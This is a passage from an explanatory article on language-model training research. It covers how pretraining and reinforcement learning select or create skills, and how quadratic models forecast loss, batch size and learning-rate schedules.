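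Skill denoising is the effect seen in the chess work. A model trained on data from 100 experts, who each knew only 20% of the facts and made independent errors, answered over 80% of questions correctly.

Skill selection can work even when most people share a misconception, provided that experts write more about what they know. Suppose a lawyer is always right about law and always wrong about medicine, and a doctor is the reverse. On a test with equal numbers of questions from each field, each scores 50%. If the lawyer wrote 90% of the text on law and the doctor 90% of the text on medicine, a model that faithfully reproduces this mixture scores 90%, even at temperature 1. The negative theorem doesn't apply, because it assumes that every expert contributes equally on every subject.

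Skill generalization, which proved much harder, means answering questions that no single expert could, by combining facts from different experts. A model with a billion weights got 34% of such questions right, compared with 20% for a simple shortcut. More varied phrasing in the training text raised the model's accuracy to 37%. Letting the model write out the intermediate fact raised accuracy above 60%, but that turns the problem back into selection, since some expert knows each step. Abreu and colleagues say their scheme does not cover the discovery of new skills.

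### Echo Chamber and what later training adds

A model might still make discoveries after pretraining, which developers now commonly follow with reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, the model attempts problems, and training makes its rewarded attempts more probable. *Echo Chamber* (2025), by Zhao, Kakade, Pehlevan and three colleagues, studies what RL adds.

Most researchers start from a company's pretrained model, whose data they can't inspect. Zhao and colleagues pretrained their own models, with 150 million and one billion weights, on public mathematical text and up to three sets of worked problems. TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 give solutions as computer code, each in its own style, and OpenMathInstruct2 gives them in ordinary language. The researchers then applied RL on GSM8K, a collection of school word problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. They could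 tell from each answer's format which part of the pretraining data it resembled.

Within one pass through the problems, the models came to use a single format almost exclusively, and accuracy rose most during this shift. One small model began with 62% of its answers in the OpenMathInstruct1 style and 28% in the TinyGSM style, yet switched almost entirely to TinyGSM, which was more accurate. When the researchers doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining, however, RL shifted the answers to that format instead, and final accuracy was lower. The billion-weight models tended to shift to ordinary language, even in a case where it was the rarest format at the start.

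Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If RL only makes existing solutions more probable, pass@1 should rise while pass@k for large k stays flat or falls. In the main example from *Echo Chamber*, pass@64 fell slightly by the end of training. But RL did more than choose a format. A model pretrained on TinyGSM alone also improved, and a billion-weight model trained with RL only on the school problems rose from 33.4% to 43.8% on MATH-500, a harder test. The largest gains on MATH-500 came from models whose pretraining data included similar problems. On recent problems from AIME, a still harder competition, pass@1 hardly moved, although pass@64 improved.

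The paper is therefore stronger evidence that abilities are selected and refined than that they are created. It also makes a more specific case for universities than Kakade did in 2021, namely that academics can control the pretraining data by training small models from scratch.

Larger models gave similar results. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that RL-trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, an original model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more problems within 128 attempts than its RL-trained version. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this, because an original model produced at least one correct chain of reasoning for 24 of 25 very hard school problems that it solved.

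Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, showed selection more directly. They taught models to solve arithmetic puzzles by working forwards, by working backwards, or by using either method at random. They then applied RL on longer puzzles, which produced no new methods. Models that knew one method levelled off at 50% to 60%, while those that knew both learned which to use and reached at least 95%. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) derives a similar result mathematically. In its model, RL strengthens the pretrained skills that a task needs and at first does little harm to the rest.

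The best evidence on the other side includes a later paper of Kakade's, *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (Bansal, Mohri and colleagues, 2026). The group, which Kakade co-advised, applied RL to a billion-weight model at many points during pretraining. After only 4 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of pretraining, RL raised the model's accuracy on GSM8K from about 2% to 18% and also raised pass@32. Pass@32 fell only when the model had first been trained on worked solutions to the same problems, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. The group concludes that this stage causes the narrowing that others had attributed to RL.

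That can't be the whole explanation, because Yue and colleagues saw narrowing in mathematics models trained without supervised fine-tuning. Pretraining may have had the same effect on those models as fine-tuning, as it probably did in *Echo Chamber*, where the pretraining data included millions of worked problems. Bansal and colleagues stopped at 32 attempts, which may be too few for the original model to catch up. Some of their early runs failed to improve at all, depending on the random seed, and direct RL was less effective on harder problems unless they added more mathematics to pretraining.

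*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) offers a way to reconcile the findings. In its controlled experiments, RL raised pass@128 only on tasks that pretraining had not covered heavily, and only when the practice problems were slightly beyond what the model could already do.

Such gains often involve combining skills. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) found in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* that models trained on a number puzzle could solve versions whose solutions had a structure absent from training. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports similar success in combining programming skills, but almost none on problems that needed a qualitatively different solution. In mathematics, however, *OMEGA* (2025) found that models that had mastered two skills separately usually failed when a problem required both.

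*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) helps explain why combination sometimes fails. Qu taught three small models to perform two operations on five-digit strings almost perfectly, but never showed them a problem that mixed the two. None of the models solved any of 150 mixed problems, even with 64 attempts at each. As in sparse parity, a nearly right answer received no reward, and two of the models still solved none after RL. The third rose to 48%. According to its training records, it had solved six of 2,000 practice problems at least once before RL, which was enough for RL to build on. Whether that ability was new or amplified is partly a matter of definition, but a developer relying on the 150 test problems would have seen no sign of it before RL.

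## 2025–2026: From explaining training to forecasting it

In July 2026 Kakade gave a plenary talk, *How Far Can Quadratics Take Us?*, at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in Seoul. The talk was about how fast the loss falls during pretraining, and which training settings make it fall with less computation or in less time, rather than about emergence. In the abstract, Kakade argued that a quadratic model, which approximates the loss by a function of second degree in the weights, is "not merely a convenient theoretical toy" but a useful guide to practice. Its advantage is that researchers can calculate exactly how training on such a function will go.

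Kakade complained in Lang's article that optimization theory had long given bounds that were "reassuring, but rarely predictive". A classic bound guarantees that a step lowers the loss if the learning rate is below 2 divided by the largest curvature, where curvature means how quickly the slope of the loss changes. A developer who follows this rule knows that training won't blow up, but not which of two safe learning rates will give the lower loss after 10,000 steps. Kakade said the quadratic model shows "which run will win, and by how much". These remarks and the abstracts are Kakade's own, but the papers behind them are joint work, mostly led by students and postdocs.

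Kakade's earlier talks were about optimizers, the rules that turn gradients into changes in the weights. Most language models train with Adam, a refinement of SGD that divides each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's gradients. In *Scaling Deep Learning Optimization* (2024), a workshop talk, Kakade reported that practical considerations often outweigh the differences in performance between common optimizers, and discussed how batch size should grow with data. A year later, in *Adam, Gauss–Newton, and What's Left on the Table for Second-Order Preconditioning* (2025), Kakade asked how much better an optimizer could be. The Gauss–Newton method, used as an ideal for comparison, needed less than a fifth as many training steps as strong Adam-type methods. It uses the curvature in all directions at once, whereas Adam treats each weight separately. Optimizers could therefore gain a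 lot from knowing the curvature, which is the main ingredient of a quadratic model.

### A network with one weight

Suppose a network has a single weight w and its loss is hw²/2, where h is the curvature. The loss is lowest at w = 0, and the exact gradient is hw. A batch of B examples gives this gradient plus a random error ξ with variance σ²/B, since an average over more examples is less noisy. *Which Algorithmic Choices Matter at Which Batch Sizes?* (2019), by a different group, had already used a noisy quadratic of this kind to study neural networks. One step of SGD is

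w ← (1 − ηh)w − ηξ

On average, each step multiplies w by 1 − ηh, which brings it closer to 0 as long as η is below 2/h. Meanwhile the noise keeps knocking it away. If V is the variance of w, one step changes it to (1 − ηh)²V + η²σ²/B. In the long run V settles where the step leaves it unchanged, so

V = ησ² / (Bh(2 − ηh))

With h = σ² = 1, η = 0.1 and B = 10, the variance is 0.0053. Halving η or doubling B reduces it to 0.0026.

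The two remedies also use data about equally well. Two steps at η = 0.05 on batches of 10 use 20 examples and multiply the average w by 0.95², or 0.9025. One step at η = 0.1 on a batch of 20 also uses 20 examples and multiplies the average w by 0.9. The larger batch gets almost the same result in half as many steps. This matters because developers can split a batch among many chips but must take the steps one after another.

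### Trading learning rate for batch size

The critical batch size is the number of examples per step beyond which larger batches no longer reduce the number of steps proportionally. Suppose a developer wants to shrink the average w by a factor of 100 and will accept a long-run variance of 0.0053. With a batch size of B = 10, the developer can use a learning rate of η = 0.1 and needs 44 steps. With B = 20, the developer can raise η to 0.19 and halve the number of steps to 22.

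This can't go on forever, because a real network has many directions with different curvatures. If the example has a second direction with a curvature of 0.01, the steep direction still limits η to 2. Each step then shrinks the distance in the shallow direction by less than 2%, so a hundredfold reduction takes more than 200 steps, however large the batch is. Once η is near its limit, extra examples reduce the noise but save hardly any steps.

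Kakade and seven co-authors measured the critical batch size of language models with 85 million to 1.2 billion weights in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?* (2024). They found that the critical batch size depends mainly on the amount of training text and grows roughly as the 0.47 power of that amount, so four times as much text nearly doubles it. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes choosing batch sizes from this formula, with a 20% safety margin.

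In *Seesaw*, Meterez, Morwani and colleagues (2025) designed a training schedule that replaces some of the usual decrease in learning rate with increases in batch size. Developers commonly lower the learning rate along a cosine curve. With plain SGD, they could instead keep the rate fixed and double the batch size whenever the curve would have halved the rate. With Adam, doubling the batch size also changes the step length. When noise dominates the gradient, the gradient's typical size is proportional to 1/√B, where B is the batch size. Adam divides by that size, so doubling the batch makes its steps √2 times longer. Seesaw therefore divides the learning rate by √2 each time it doubles the batch.

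The theory also limits the saving to about 36% of the steps. Each step of the new schedule replaces several cosine steps whose learning rates add up to the peak rate. The average rate on the cosine curve is 2/π of the peak, or about 64%, so the new schedule needs at least 64% as many steps.

The group trained models with 150, 300 and 600 million weights on 20 tokens per weight, a standard ratio known as Chinchilla scale, at roughly their critical batch sizes. The final losses were 3.0346, 2.8700 and 2.7132 with Seesaw, and 3.0353, 2.8696 and 2.7128 with the cosine schedule. Seesaw took about 36% fewer steps but used the same total computation, so it saves time only for a developer who has enough chips.

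The analysis also predicted that a more aggressive schedule, which quadruples the batch without lowering the learning rate, would become unstable, and such schedules did perform worse. Seesaw itself fell behind when the initial batch was well above the critical size. With batches of 1,024, four times the critical size, the smallest model ended at 3.1318 instead of 3.1214, and the gap grew with larger batches. The derivation assumes that noise dominates the gradient, which stops being true for very large batches.

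### Training without a fixed end

A cosine schedule requires the developer to decide in advance when training will end. If the run stops early, the learning rate is still high and the weights are still noisy. The quadratic model suggests that averaging the weights over many recent steps can also reduce the noise. In the example with one weight, the average over the last T steps has a variance of about σ²/(Bh²T). For T = 1,000 that is 0.0001, compared with 0.0053 for the latest w alone. The formula doesn't include the learning rate, so there is less need to lower it.

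Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime Pretraining*, tested this on models with 150 and 300 million weights, each trained on up to about 106 billion tokens. That is 32 times the Chinchilla amount for the smaller model and 16 times for the larger. They tried two schedules that don't require setting the training length in advance, one with a constant learning rate and one in which the rate eventually falls as 1/√t. They ran each once, with averaged weights, and compared the results with a cosine schedule that had a separate, tuned run for every training length.

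When the researchers chose the settings at four times the Chinchilla amount and kept them, the smaller model's loss stayed within about 0.005 of the cosine schedule's for the rest of the run. The larger model beat the cosine schedule at every length from that point on. Both models did worse at the shortest length. The group has no principled way to decide when to choose the settings. The researchers also ran a harder test with batches of 4,096 examples, where the noise is so low that lowering the learning rate should bring little benefit. As predicted, a constant rate with averaging generally beat the cosine schedule on runs longer than the Chinchilla amount.

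### The limits of momentum

Most optimizers use momentum, which replaces the latest gradient with a running average of recent ones. The ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest, κ, is 100 in the example with two directions. If the gradients are exact, the number of steps grows with κ for ordinary gradient descent and with √κ for momentum, so momentum is roughly ten times faster in this example.

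Noisy gradients take away part of this advantage. In *Compute Efficiency and Serial Runtime Tradeoffs for Stochastic Momentum Methods*, Morwani, Meterez and colleagues (2026) studied linear regression, which fits a straight-line relation and has an exactly quadratic loss. They proved that at any batch size, standard momentum reduces the total number of examples SGD needs by at most a constant factor. But momentum raises the critical batch size by up to a factor of √κ so, like Seesaw, it can shorten training by using more chips at once.

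They tested this only on simulated regression problems. For language models, they cite a 2025 study by Marek and colleagues, who found no benefit from momentum at small batch sizes. In the ICML abstract, Kakade says that the bounds suggest fundamental limits on "what any first-order method can achieve", meaning any method that uses only gradients. But the theorems cover only standard momentum and a variant called accelerated SGD, and the variant does need fewer examples than SGD on some problems when batches are small.

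### How quadratic real training is

A successful schedule is only indirect evidence for the quadratic model, because another theory might recommend the same schedule. In *A Defense of the Quadratic Model* (2026), Meterez, Nair and four colleagues, including Kakade as fifth author, tested the approximation directly. They trained a model with 150 million weights on 3 billion tokens and saved a copy after every tenth of the run. From each copy, they continued training for another tenth of the run, but on a quadratic approximation of the loss around that point. Then they put the resulting weights into the real network and measured its loss.

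The table gives the share of the whole run for which the quadratic predicted the fall in loss to within 10%. Each test stopped at 10% of the run, so that is the highest possible value.

| Training completed at the start | Batch of 1 | Batch of 64 | Batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| 50% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.9% |
| 70% | 1.0% | 1.9% | 4.8% |
| 80% | 5.5% | 5.2% | 6.5% |
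| 90% | 9.0% | 8.4% | 10.0% |

In the abstract of a follow-up talk, *How far does Taylor's Theorem take us in deep learning?*, Kakade said that linearized models track the true loss "for a meaningful window" and continue to do so deep into training. A linearized model treats the network's output as a linear function of the weights but keeps the usual loss. It was generally more accurate than the full quadratic approximation. But neither approximation works well until late in training, when most of the fall in loss is over.

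The results in the table also come from runs with a cosine schedule. With a constant learning rate, both approximations followed the real loss very poorly, even with averaged weights. Yet a constant rate with averaging is one of the two schedules that *Anytime Pretraining* recommends. The schedule works, but evidently not because the loss is close to quadratic around each point of the run.

The group also measured the curvature. The Hessian, the full table of second derivatives, would have more than 10¹⁶ entries for this model, too many to store. A computer can still multiply the Hessian by a list of numbers without writing it out. The Lanczos method repeats such multiplications and uses the results to estimate how many directions have each level of curvature. The researchers used 1,200 multiplications per measurement, each computed over 10 million tokens. The intermediate results took up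 about 750 gigabytes, which they spread over 16 H100s in the Kempner cluster.

Beyond the steepest directions, curvature fell off as a power law with the same shape at every batch size. But the group's earlier theorem behind the 1/√t schedule assumes that the remaining error is concentrated in relatively few directions, and the measured error was spread much more evenly.

The defence is also limited because its quadratic leaves out part of the real curvature. A real network's loss curves downwards in some directions, so h is negative there and each step multiplies w by 1 + η|h|. With h = −0.01 and η = 0.1, the factor is only 1.001, but over 10,000 steps w grows about 22,000-fold. A lower learning rate only delays this growth. To avoid it, Meterez and colleagues used the Gauss–Newton matrix, which omits the part of the Hessian responsible for negative curvature.

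*Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* (Cai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied this failure in language models with 43 to 787 million weights. It examined more than 3,000 saved copies from over 100 runs and found negative curvature throughout. A full quadratic approximation would therefore diverge at any learning rate, but the real training stayed stable. An earlier version that Cai and colleagues presented at the ICLR conference reached the same conclusion for models with up to 1.7 billion weights.

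They then cancelled out the negative curvature and found a second failure. In one example, the corrected quadratic was stable at the learning rate in use but diverged when they raised that rate by 20%. Training often ran this close to the stability limit, and sometimes beyond it, without diverging. The effect disappeared at small batch sizes and once the learning rate had fallen far enough.

Meterez and colleagues dispute the finding about small batches. They point out that Cai's group simulated at most 50 steps, which cover very little text when batches are small. Their tests ran for a tenth of the training text and varied both batch size and learning rate. They found training within a factor of two of the limit at every batch size, but only after excluding the most extreme 1% of text sequences, because nearly every setting diverged when those were included. The groups also disagree about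 the size of the negative curvature. Cai and colleagues put it below a tenth of the largest positive curvature after the opening phase, while Meterez and colleagues found it at least as large as the positive curvature at medium and large batch sizes.

They agree on the main point, that much of pretraining takes place near the learning rate at which a quadratic approximation fails. Training moves away from that limit as the learning rate falls. Meterez and colleagues suspect this is why the approximation works late in cosine runs but works badly at a constant rate.

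### Which outcomes it can forecast

Some of the best evidence that training can be forecast comes from outside Kakade's group. In *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, Li and Maddison (2026) derived a formula for a language model's loss by modelling its training as SGD on a noisy quadratic. A larger model corresponds to more directions to train in, a larger batch to less noise, and a longer run to more steps. They fitted the formula's seven constants to runs that used less compute, then predicted the loss of runs that used more. As the gap in compute grew, these predictions stayed more accurate than those of the usual scaling law, which does not include batch size.

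Li and Maddison fit their quadratic to observed losses rather than deriving it from the curvature of a real network, so it can forecast well even if the true loss is far from quadratic around most points of a run. Kakade's results may also forecast well in that case. Seesaw's 36% is a quantitative forecast, but many of the other theorems hold only up to unknown constant factors, so they can be used to predict how a result will scale but not a particular loss.

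All these forecasts are about the loss and the settings that lower it. They do not predict when a model will gain a particular ability, and Kakade does not claim in his abstracts that they do. The simplified parity network from 2022 shows how a quadratic approximation can miss such a gain. Its three relevant weights grow from 0.1 to 1 at an increasing rate. The Gauss–Newton approximation at the starting point leaves out the curvature that makes them speed up, so it predicts steady growth at the initial rate. By the time the weights actually reach 1, it would put them at only 0.19. The predicted correlation with the answer would then be 0.007, although the network is already right every time. A researcher who kept recalculating the approximation during training would see the weights speed up, but only as it happened.
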